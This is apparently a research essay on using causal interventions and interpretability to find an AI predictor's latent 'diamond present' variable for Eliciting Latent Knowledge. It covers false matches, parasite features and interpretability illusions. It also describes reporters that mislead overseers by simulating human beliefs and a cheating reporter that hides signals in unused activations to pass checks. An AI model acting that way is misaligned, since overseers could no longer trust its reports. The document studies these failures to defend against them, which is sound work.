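Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a concept itself from whatever the activations contain, while a weak probe can miss a concept that is there. Researchers proposed correcting for the probe's accuracy on random labels, as in the BERT experiment, reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, measuring how briefly the labels can be described with the probe's help, or finding concepts without labels. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved, and they have no general rule for alignment maps either. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise examining the trade-off between accuracy and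 complexity case by case.

A network with random weights is a useful comparison, like random labels for probes. With familiar names, the most complex map scored nearly 100% on both the random and the trained Pythia model, so we can't infer from that score what the model learned. With unfamiliar names, it succeeded only on the trained model, and this difference must come from training. It seems sensible to report both comparisons for any flexible map. But when a map is trained on people's judgments about the vault, we can test how well it generalises only on cases that people can judge.

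Two papers from late 2026 suggest that complexity may not be quite the right thing to limit. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, studied how changing the coordinates affects a correct abstraction, in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for D and another for C, both 0 or 1. If we replace D's coordinate with one that is 1 when exactly one of D and C is 1, no information is lost. But D now depends on both coordinates, so to set D to 0 we have to copy the current value of C into the new coordinate, instead of fixing one coordinate at a constant.

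If we change coordinates only within each block, each concept stays in its own block, however complicated the change. Zaghw and colleagues proved that such changes, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, are the only ones that preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. A map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. So non-linearity is harmless as long as it doesn't mix concepts that should be separate. This result helps once someone has found the right blocks, which a search for the diamond has to do.

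Requiring the map to be linear doesn't guarantee that a match is genuine. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found linear maps that pass the test by connecting directions the network itself doesn't connect.

### What counts as a quantity

The Ramsey sentence for the toy vault model begins with "there are quantities t, c, d and a in the predictor" but doesn't define what counts as a quantity. If any invertible function of the activations counts as one, almost every accurate predictor has a d that behaves as the sentence requires, whether or not it uses any information about the diamond.

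Lewis's detective story avoids this difficulty because it is about three people, and we already know what a person is. If we also allowed a suspect who consists of Plum until noon and Peacock afterwards, many more trios would fit the story, and by Lewis's rule the name X would refer to nobody. Lewis addressed the general problem in 1984, in response to another of Putnam's arguments, by proposing that words refer to relatively natural things and properties in preference to artificial combinations like this one.

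For a predictor, the choice of permitted maps has to take the place of naturalness. The predictor that stored the theft and the screen in two mixed neurons has no variable for the theft if we allow only whole neurons, but it has one if we allow rotations. The layer that stored only the video and the number of the input has no single coordinate for the diamond under any linear map, but it has a perfect one if we allow every invertible map. The causal role is the same in each case, so it can identify the diamond's variable only after someone has decided which maps to allow. If that decision is wrong, the search may find a false variable or miss a real one.

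## Several mappings that pass the same test

Allowing only whole neurons or linear maps rules out contrived matches like the false diamond variable, but more than one match can remain. A network can still fit several algorithms, or fit one algorithm in several places. A linear map can also combine two unrelated directions into something that behaves like one variable.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

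In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to go through its possible explanations one by one, which they did in two ways.

One method started with parts of the network. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections, and it is perfect if it still computes XOR after we delete everything else. The network had 85 perfect circuits. The researchers then looked for logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could be computing, given the gates they had already assigned to the neurons feeding it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such assignments each, or 45,543 in total.

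The other approach started from algorithms. XOR can be computed as "X1 or X2, but not both" or as "X1 without X2, or X2 without X1", and the two produce different intermediate values. The researchers listed 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT that fit the network's depth. They tested two of them with interchange interventions, trying every set of neurons as a site for each intermediate variable. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each of the two algorithms. The flexible maps of the previous section can't explain this result, because every variable here corresponds to a group of whole neurons.

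Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

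It is unclear how much of this carries over to a large predictor. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this nearly repeats the first experiment. A predictor that forecasts many kinds of scene is more like the networks trained on several gates, which had fewer explanations, though nobody has shown that the number falls to one.

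Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing a stricter requirement from causal abstraction, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation may only need to help people predict and control the network. For the vault, uniqueness matters if the explanations disagree about the diamond.

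### Relabelling and rivalry

The counts leave out relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1, but two explanations count as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the same algorithm. This is too strict for our purpose. If one layer of the predictor stores D and the next layer copies it, both sites pass the same tests, and a reporter can read either one. For us, two matches conflict only if they would give different answers about the diamond in some situation.

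Whether two mappings are rivals can depend on which situations we consider. In the toy vault model, only theft removes the diamond, so a record of theft is as good as a record of whether the diamond is there. If the owner can also take the diamond to a jeweller, the pedestal may be empty without a theft. The two records then disagree, but swaps that involve only thefts will not reveal the disagreement.

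Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a general criterion in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this criterion, "diamond present" and "diamond absent" are the same variable with different labels. D and the appearance variable A are different variables, because the predictor that mixed theft and screen in two neurons had a direction that passed as D but none that passed as A.

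Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They make variants of two models by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map converts one model's activations into another's. If the two models share an interpretation, a model should be no more similar to its own variant than to the other model. Each of n rounds makes this comparison from both sides, and s counts how often a model's own variant is the closer one. The score, which they call congruity, is

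1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the result is a coin toss, s/n and congruity are both about 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the congruity score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They also applied the score to language models that work out who received an object in a sentence. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models do this differently from GPT-2 models. Congruity between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within each family.

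This could help if someone built a small predictor with a known diamond variable and wanted to know whether a large predictor works the same way. It doesn't help us choose between two candidates inside one predictor, because it compares whole models and doesn't identify what any variable represents.

### A direction that borrows its effect

Other false matches come from the mathematics of swapping along a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons. To put it in terms of the vault, let the input x be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone, and suppose there are no screens. The hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

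0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x.

Neuron h1 records whether the diamond is present, but later computation doesn't use it. Neuron h2 could change the output, but it is 0 for every input. Only h3 carries x to the output.

Copying h3 from one run to another has the expected effect, but so does copying along the direction (0.707, 0.707, 0), which mixes h1 and h2 equally and leaves h3 unchanged. Suppose the base has a diamond, so its neurons are (1, 0, 1), and the source has none, so its neurons are (0, 0, 0). The source's value along this direction is 0.707 lower than the base's. Lowering the base by that amount along the direction gives (0.5, −0.5, 1). The output is then −1 + 1 = 0, so the video shows an empty pedestal even though h3 is still 1.

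Patching a direction in a model's activations can change the output as if that direction represented the concept, even when the model doesn't normally use it that way. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It can happen when the direction combines a disconnected neuron, whose activation differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant neuron, which can affect the output but normally has about the same activation for every input. Patching along the direction uses the difference in the first neuron to change the second, and this changes the output. Methods like distributed alignment search (DAS) select directions only by their effect on outputs, so they may find such a direction.

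Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the task from the Pythia experiments. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 uses a signal for whether the giver was named first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In the table, a fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer scored the right name above the wrong one.

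| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that later weights use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that later weights use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

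Copying one direction in the block had a much larger effect than copying the entire block, which would be strange if the block stored the signal. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect, but the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h3, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine, also fails the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, copying along the second part alone keeps only 20% of the effect. More generally, they see no reason why the activations that inputs produce should have no component in directions that later weights map to zero.

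The 20% figure comes from using the second part at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Rescaled to that length, (0, 0.4, 0.2) has the full effect because it points along the output weights. What remains of the mixed direction also has the full effect, for the same reason. With a single output, h3 and the illusion give the same result on the test, so the small network doesn't settle the argument.

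Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the experiment. The direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the fall in preference, because a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50% although the answer stayed the same. When they repeated the search, they reached an IIA of 4% in the block and 70% in the residual stream. The two groups therefore agree about where the signal is in GPT-2, and a researcher who insisted on a high IIA would not have been misled here.

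The remaining disagreement is about what makes a direction genuine. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small network we could rotate the coordinates so that the mixed direction takes over the role of h3. They don't think the same argument works for GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components of the model.

In the vault example, a reporter that reads the mixed direction would get 0.707x in an ordinary run, and that value comes entirely from h1. This works as long as h1 and h3 agree. But training corrects the predictor only when its forecasts are wrong, and h1 has no effect on them. If h1 and h3 disagreed in an unfamiliar situation, the reporter would be wrong even though the forecast was still right.

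### States that no input produces

The small network never reaches the swapped state (0.5, −0.5, 1) by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that such states are common. Suppose the activations for ordinary inputs fill a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that something similar can happen for nearly every shape, except boxes lined up with the coordinates.

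A divergence of this kind is harmless if it does not affect later computation. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never use. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is above 0. They shift a class B input by the average difference between the classes, and the network now outputs A. But the only unit above 0 is one that stays at 0 for every ordinary input of either class, so it is unclear what the experiment shows about how the network normally classifies inputs as A.

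The damage may also stay hidden until something else changes. In an extended version of the example, the network normally gives a third answer, C, only when a separate signal exceeds 1, but after the shift a signal of 0.75 is enough. Researchers can't test every context, so they will miss some of these effects.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that later layers cancel matters for a claim about how those layers work, but not for a claim about the output. They have no general way to classify divergences. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped state towards the average of ordinary states with the same high-level values. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty made the states more natural without reducing IIA.

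This remedy can fail in the vault example. To distinguish the diamond variable from the theft variable, we need a state in which the diamond is gone but no thief took it. If a layer stores both facts, no input in the toy model produces that combination, so this intervention, like some of the most useful ones, must deliberately create an unnatural state.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often a search exploits a hidden pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but a swap could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful swaps had depended on them.

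DAS was run on the choice between "he" and "she" with the planted pathways in place. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes got most of their effect from the planted pathway. For the choice between "is" and "are", the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in the largest model. A search may therefore select a shortcut over the model's own mechanism if the shortcut is easier to use.

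Measuring how far a swapped state lies from ordinary ones didn't reveal the problem. On the "he" and "she" task, the swaps that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had more success when they held every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. For the three kinds of pathway that push single neurons out of their normal range, this test ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time. For the fourth kind, where only the combination of neurons is unusual, it did so 39–70% of the time in the three larger models (chance is 50%).

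In models without planted pathways, almost no success from standard methods depended on neurons leaving their normal range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the few successes DAS had on verbs looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. So a hidden pathway can badly mislead a search, but there is little evidence that ordinary models contain many of the kind this test can detect, and the test misses nearly all of the other kind.

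### Parasite features

A false match can also involve directions that the network's activations normally vary along or that the network normally uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues study a linear map that joins a discriminative direction, along which two groups of inputs differ, to a steering direction, which changes the output. The network doesn't use the first direction to set the second, but a swap makes the two act as one variable.

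Suppose a late layer of the vault's predictor holds four numbers.

- R is 1 if a thief takes the diamond and 0 if not. It is left over from earlier processing, and later layers ignore it.
- A is 1 if the scene would show a diamond in normal light.
- C is 1 if a screen showing a diamond covers the camera.
- L is the effect of unusual lighting on the pedestal. It is 0 in normal light, −1 if a shadow hides whatever is there, and 1 if a reflection makes the pedestal seem to hold a diamond.

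Later layers show a diamond if max(A + L, C) is above 0.5. No number in this layer both represents the diamond and affects the video. Yet we can use the new coordinates x = R and y = R + L, leave A and C as they are, and assign x to D, with 0 meaning "present". This map is linear and invertible. If we replace x with the source's value and keep y, the lighting becomes

L_new = L_base + R_base − R_source.

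Copying from a case where the theft is in plain view into one where the diamond is safe and the camera is clear gives L = −1, so A + L = 0 and the pedestal looks empty. Copying in the other direction gives L = 1, and a diamond appears. If the base has a screen, C = 1 and the video shows a diamond whatever the lighting. In normal light, all 16 swaps therefore match the toy vault model, even though the first kind of swap hides the diamond in a shadow instead of removing it.

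A linear map can do this here because the effect of L already depends on the screen in the right way. No linear map could do it for the layer that stored only the video and the number of the input.

### When a linear map can make the connection

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always join two directions in this way if three conditions hold. First, after we centre the data, one group of inputs lies above d along the discriminative direction and the other lies below −d. Second, moving beyond a threshold s along the steering direction gives the output for one value of the hypothesised variable, and moving below −s gives the output for the other. Third, the two directions are not parallel.

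Let m be how far a swap pushes the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference that it reads. A swap between the two groups has to push far enough to cross the threshold from any starting point:

2dm > max + s,

where max is the furthest that any ordinary input lies along the steering direction. A swap within a group must not change the output, so

m × spread < gap,

where spread is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction, and gap is the shortest distance from an ordinary input to a threshold. A suitable m exists if

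gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d.

In the vault example, d and s are 0.5, max is 0 and gap is 0.5, so m must be above 0.5, and the map above uses m = 1. If the theft record varied by up to 0.1 within each group, with the groups still 1 apart, m could be anything between 0.5 and 5. These conditions are easy to meet, and none requires the network to connect the two directions.

The proof also requires that the network's ordinary outputs already match the hypothesis, because a swap within a group should not change them. Our predictor meets this requirement.

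A rotation is more limited because it has to read and write along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires d > max + s and a limit on the variation within groups. Our example narrowly fails this condition, because an equal mixture of R and −L transfers only half of the difference in R. If the predictor stored R as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, that mixture would pass all 16 swaps, and classical DAS could then find the parasite too.

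### Verbs that follow gender, and numbers that carry

To see whether this happens in trained models, Sutter and colleagues invented an agreement rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They used Pythia-1B, a language model that handles normal agreement well. Their map rotates the activations, then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and they swap one of those two. This map is only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

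The map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs. Copying a subject's gender strongly changed which verb form Pythia preferred, with the largest effect in layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker effect in Pythia, but in GPT-2 Medium a rotation did as well as the more flexible map. At the best layer, it made the intended verb form about 13 times as likely relative to the other form. These results don't show that the models normally choose verbs by gender. Pythia doesn't follow that rule in ordinary runs, so the match holds only under swaps and isn't a full abstraction.

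The second task is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. When we add 27 and 64, the last digits sum to 11, so we carry 1 and get 91. If we copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum, the answer should become 81. Mueller and colleagues included the carry as a variable in their benchmark, and rotations could not isolate it well in Llama-3.1-8B. With the new map, swaps at layer 20 succeeded on at least 96.6% of test cases. A researcher might reasonably conclude from this result that they had found the carry variable in the model.

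But Sutter and colleagues could train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, and each version also succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. In ordinary addition, a carry from the last digit adds 10, never one of these smaller amounts. The map seems to have read the carry from one direction and adjusted the answer along another, and the researchers chose 10 as the size of the adjustment.

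A parasite can also pass on new test cases. In one experiment, Llama had to judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". A map trained to make the answer depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment also worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, making the intended answer 37 times as likely relative to the other. The non-linear maps that matched untrained networks had failed when the names changed, but a parasite can generalise because both of its directions do.

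### Checking for a parasite

Sutter and colleagues used two checks. In the first, they moved inputs to points all over the plane formed by the two trained coordinates and mapped how the model's output changed. For both the gender rule and the carry, the two groups of inputs were separate along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. All the ordinary inputs lay in an area where the output stayed the same. For comparison, they mapped genuine subject-verb agreement and found that singular and plural subjects already lay in the areas that produced singular and plural verbs.

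In our predictor, we could plot R on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis, using inputs with a clear camera. Moving horizontally would not change the video, while moving vertically would. This is good evidence that R does not change the video, but it doesn't show that R is useless to a reporter. If the predictor had recorded that a diamond was missing but used a shortcut to forecast a particular video, changing that record would not change the video either. ELK is partly about finding such knowledge.

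The second check is to delete the two-dimensional subspace and see whether the model can still do the task. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition was 99.1% before the deletion and 98.8% after. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. So Llama adds almost as well without the supposed carry variable.

Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop is strong evidence but not proof. Llama might also have a genuine carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form. Deletion could also mislead in the other direction. Removing R and L from the predictor would worsen its forecasts for rooms with shadows. The drop would come from losing L, but someone could take it as evidence that the combined "diamond" variable was real. Sutter and colleagues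 could not use this check on the gender rule, because Pythia doesn't follow that rule.

Comparing several hypotheses may be the most useful precaution. If a map can make the carry worth 3 as easily as 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence. For the vault, we could try to train a map under which removing the diamond turns on the sprinklers in the video. If that map works as well as the one under which removing the diamond makes the pedestal look empty, we should distrust both results.

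A parasite removes the swap test's apparent advantage over a probe, which was that it checks that the predictor uses what we read. The effect on the video comes from L, so a perfect score is no better evidence about R than a probe would give. In our example R happens to be an accurate record of theft, and a reporter that read it would be right. But suppose R recorded only the thefts that a guard would notice. It would have the same value as before in every case that people could label, so the same map would join it to L and pass the same swaps. The reporter would then report that the diamond was safe after any theft that a guard would miss.

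## Telling the diamond from what people will believe about it

A reporter that says the diamond is safe after every theft a guard would miss is nearly a human simulator. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to rule out such reporters, and some of their ideas rely on causal structure. The direct translator's answers depend on a cause of the predicted video, while the human simulator's answers depend on the video itself.

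### Penalising reporters that read late variables

The predictor computes the forecast video last. A reporter that needs the video to say whether the diamond is there is suspicious, because the predictor should have computed that earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for all the computation that goes into the activations it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, since the reporter could otherwise read only the inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

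Suppose the predictor determines whether a screen covers the camera after 10 units of computation, determines whether there is a theft after 60, and finishes the video after 100. The direct translator can answer after 60 units. The human simulator needs all 100, because a late frame could change a person's mind, for instance if the thief's screen rips.

In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then decides whether to take the diamond. The tampering determines what people will believe before the thief's decision determines whether the diamond will be there. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so.

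In the toy vault model, this reporter stops when it finds that C = 1, because A = max(D, C) is then 1 whatever happens to the diamond. If a screen covers the camera in 1% of the training cases, the reporter's average penalty is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.5, slightly less than the direct translator's 60. If the diamond is safe in all of those cases, the two reporters also give the same answers, so the penalty favours the wrong one.

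### Stories that fit the video too well

Another of their proposals is to look for a pattern that arises when someone reasons backwards from a video. Suppose that, for some group of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all seems well. Some of these plans repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this access corrupts the camera, so for those plans it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People notice the memory access but don't see why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

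For these plans, about half of the predicted videos show a safe diamond. A person who sees such a video thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a successful defence in about 25%, and both in under 1%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without this negative correlation.

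We could penalise reporters whose answers show this negative correlation, but a reporter can learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappears or even reverses. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a reporter could look more consistent than the direct translator.

### Letting the reporter define the intervention

The researcher Abram Demski proposed intervening on the predictor instead of only comparing answers. The Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest drew 197 proposals, and its prize list credits this approach to Demski alone.

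1. Choose a case and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose one question and a different answer to it, either at random or by asking the person.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and have people judge whether its answers are plausible.

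Demski's own account, *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), starts from a simpler idea. A computer model of a hurricane resembles the hurricane causally, since changing the air pressure at one point in the model has much the same consequences as it would in the storm. Demski rejects looking inside the predictor for computations that resemble the human's model in this way, because a predictor that infers causes from evidence can compute things in a different order. Step 3 instead requires the reporter to say how to make the predictor reason as if something had been different. The reporter must then answer each question separately, without being told what has changed.

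In one run of the toy vault model, the diamond is safe behind a screen, and the person knows about the screen. The direct translator reads d and the human simulator reads a.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that turns "yes" into "no" | d from 1 to 0 | a from 1 to 0 |
| Video after recomputing | Diamond | Empty pedestal |
| Plausible with the screen in place? | Yes | No |

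The person expects the screen to hide the loss, so the second story is wrong. This evidence doesn't require anyone to recognise a hidden theft.

People have to judge the answers as results of an intervention, though. After the intervention, the direct translator's answers are that the diamond is gone and that nobody stole it. Someone who read these answers as an ordinary report would find them odd and might penalise the direct translator even though it is honest.

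### How the reporter can cheat

The first counterexample is a predictor that doesn't store facts in fixed places. It might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, where each claim's position depends on what else the predictor detected and when. A reporter for this predictor must search the list every time, which makes it unclear what the smallest change to "diamond present" is, or which later computations should follow from it.

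In the second counterexample, a bad reporter exploits the search for the smallest change. Suppose the predictor's state includes a number s that is always 0 and that nothing else uses. The reporter acts as a human simulator while s is 0. If s is 1, it gives the answers a person would give about a scenario in which the diamond is gone. Other values of s stand for other scenarios.

In a large network, d might be spread over thousands of activations. Changing s would then be a much smaller edit, so the search would choose it. The answers would be entirely plausible, because they come from the human model that people use to judge them, but they would not use the predictor's own representation of the diamond.

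*ELK Thought Dump* describes the same kind of cheating and notes that the bad reporter always reads its instructions from the same place, which could help detect it. But the reporter could vary the place, so penalizing this habit may not work. Random noise might erase a message, but the reporter can repeat it in many places, and the noise may also disrupt the honest reporter. A second reporter could read the edited state, since it might not share the first one's code, but reporters trained in similar ways may develop similar codes.

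### What interchange interventions prevent

An interchange intervention takes its new values from a real run on another input, so a reporter can't write a message into them. The test also compares the predictor's actual video with the toy model's prediction. With a clear camera, changing s would leave a diamond in the video when the toy model predicts an empty pedestal, so the false signal would fail the test however well the reporter described an empty pedestal.

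This protection weakens once researchers train an alignment map, because training rewards any map that produces the right video, even one that relies on a parasite feature. Such a feature requires a direction that changes the output, rather than the place to write a message that the bad reporter required.

Swaps don't remove the first counterexample either. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" is the third claim in one run and the seventeenth in another, copying the third claim between them moves some other fact. A search that chooses the location separately for each input can track the claim as its position changes, but it also has more freedom to find effective swaps that don't correspond to the diamond.

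Interchange interventions don't solve the problem by the worst-case standard that Christiano and colleagues use, because any coherent counterexample counts, even if it describes an unlikely predictor. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The standard is probably too strict for someone with one particular predictor, since they can check whether that predictor stores facts in stable places or has unused numbers that could serve as signals.

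The theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes indifference between candidate reporters. Choosing a reporter by how its variable behaves under swaps can at least avoid that indifference, unless two candidates pass all the swaps.

### "Diamond present" and "no theft"

Some candidates always pass together because they have the same role. In the toy vault model, the diamond's presence and a record of the theft are two such candidates. The variable N is 1 if there is no theft.

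If the predictor stores N and D at separate sites, we can alter one and see whether the other changes too. But the result depends on which one the predictor infers first, and it may use a single quantity for both.

Adding the owner's trips to the jeweller to the human model seems to help. We can then copy D or N from a run with such a trip into an ordinary run with a clear camera. Copying D empties the pedestal, while copying N leaves the diamond in the video.

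We can now redefine N as 1 if there was neither a theft nor a trip to the jeweller. N then equals D in every run of the new model. If we added a fire, N would be 1 if there was no theft, trip or fire. However long the list gets, "none of the listed things happened" has the same role as "diamond present". The two differ only when something that isn't on the list removes the diamond, and a powerful search for plans might find such an event.

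We could list what people know about diamonds in general instead of what can happen to this one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models quarks, and a person who knows only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A few of these facts might pick out the right configuration of quarks, and the rest would then serve as a check. This is close to Ramsey's method of definition. But "what people would take for a diamond" satisfies most of the same facts, and nobody has shown that a simple set of constraints would exclude it.

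People may also be unsure of the causal structure itself. *ELK Thought Dump* suggests giving each possible human model a probability and averaging the mismatch over all of them. This avoids relying on one mistaken human model, but doesn't help if every human model leaves out the same event.

### A scale under the pedestal

Requiring the predictor to forecast more than the video separates D from A more effectively. Suppose the pedestal contains a scale whose reading W is 1 if it registers the diamond's weight. Then W = D, with or without a screen. If the predictor computes both forecasts from d, copying d changes both, while copying a changes only the video forecast.

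For a site that carries A, a swap now succeeds only if

max(1 − T_source, C_source) = max(1 − T_source, C_base)

and T_source = T_base, since the scale's reading still comes from the base. This holds for 6 of the 16 pairs of inputs, so the appearance variable's score falls from 75% to 37.5%. A site that carries D still scores 100%.

The scale helps tell D from A even if nobody tampers. When the video was the only output and the camera was always clear, D and A both scored 100%. With the scale added, A matches on only 2 of the 4 pairs, because the diamond affects both the picture and the weight, while its appearance affects only the picture.

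"No theft" passes this test too, because it also affects both outputs. "An object with the look and weight of the diamond" passes as well, but it would mislead a reporter if a thief left a good enough copy.

### Fakes

Suppose a thief may leave a glass copy, and let G be 1 if there is one. The camera is the only sensor again, so the picture depends on

P = max(D, G),

which is 1 if anything on the pedestal looks like the diamond. The appearance is A = max(P, C). A predictor that forecasts only the video can work with P and may have no variable for the real diamond.

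If our tests include a glass copy that we know about, P fails. Copying D from a run with a theft and a fake into a run with a theft in plain view should leave the pedestal empty, but copying P puts a diamond-like object there. With these tests, the search correctly finds nothing if the predictor has no variable for D. But if we never thought of fakes, G is 0 in every test, so P equals D and passes them all.

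It is unclear whether such a predictor contains any hidden knowledge. In the clearest cases of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues describe, the fact has observable effects, and some feature of the computation improves the forecasts by tracking that fact. But once a perfect copy has replaced the real diamond, the real diamond's absence may have no effect on the video. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

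We may do better to ask about the object's history. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that somebody removes at 7:05pm and replaces with one chosen to look identical. An AI system may represent the world in terms of fields and have no criterion for what makes a chair the same chair. It would still be wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, since someone deliberately matched the replacement to the original.

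For the vault, the useful variable may therefore be whether anyone replaced the object on the pedestal. A predictor that forecasts a perfect match after a break-in probably needs to represent the plan that produces it. The researchers treat such a quick swap as a central example of an undetectable robbery, and slowly replacing the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms over many years as a marginal one.

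### Plans that nobody can label

All these tests require people to know what happened in the runs they use. Giving people more data may not be enough. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends all its camera and LiDAR data to both an AI system and a person. LiDAR measures distances with laser light, and the person sees the same LiDAR points as the system but can't interpret them.

One proposal is to train the reporter in a simulated vault, since the people who wrote the simulation would know whether the diamond was there. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough, and a reporter might translate directly in simulation but not in the real world. Others suggested training on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter could instead learn to predict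 the judgments of an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the training data but still misses some kinds of tampering.

*ELK Thought Dump* describes the extreme case of a better evaluator, in which people have a complete record of the predictor's computation and can think about it for as long as they like. The right answer is taken to be whatever they would conclude. If some other reporter deserved more trust, they would work that out and adopt its answers. But the paper gives no method for interpreting the record, and Demski concedes that the proposal is a bit absurd.

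Swaps offer a way to learn about D without a label for it. Take a plan that nobody understands, and copy C from a run with a clear camera. With C at 0, the forecast becomes

V = max(D, 0) = D.

If there was a hidden theft, the video now shows an empty pedestal, because we have in effect removed the screen inside the predictor. To do this, we must identify the variable for the screen, which may be easier than identifying the one for the diamond. *ELK Thought Dump* quotes another researcher, John Wentworth, who also focused on whether there is a screen in front of the camera.

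The method might even work on a predictor that saves computation by ignoring the diamond whenever a screen is up. Once C is 0, later layers may compute D, provided they still have the information. The method fails if the plan falsifies what we see in some other way, for instance by replacing the recording after it leaves the camera. A glass copy would also still look like a diamond to us. Even for screens, we have to assume that the site for C still carries C in plans unlike those people have labelled.

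### When the predictor changes its representation

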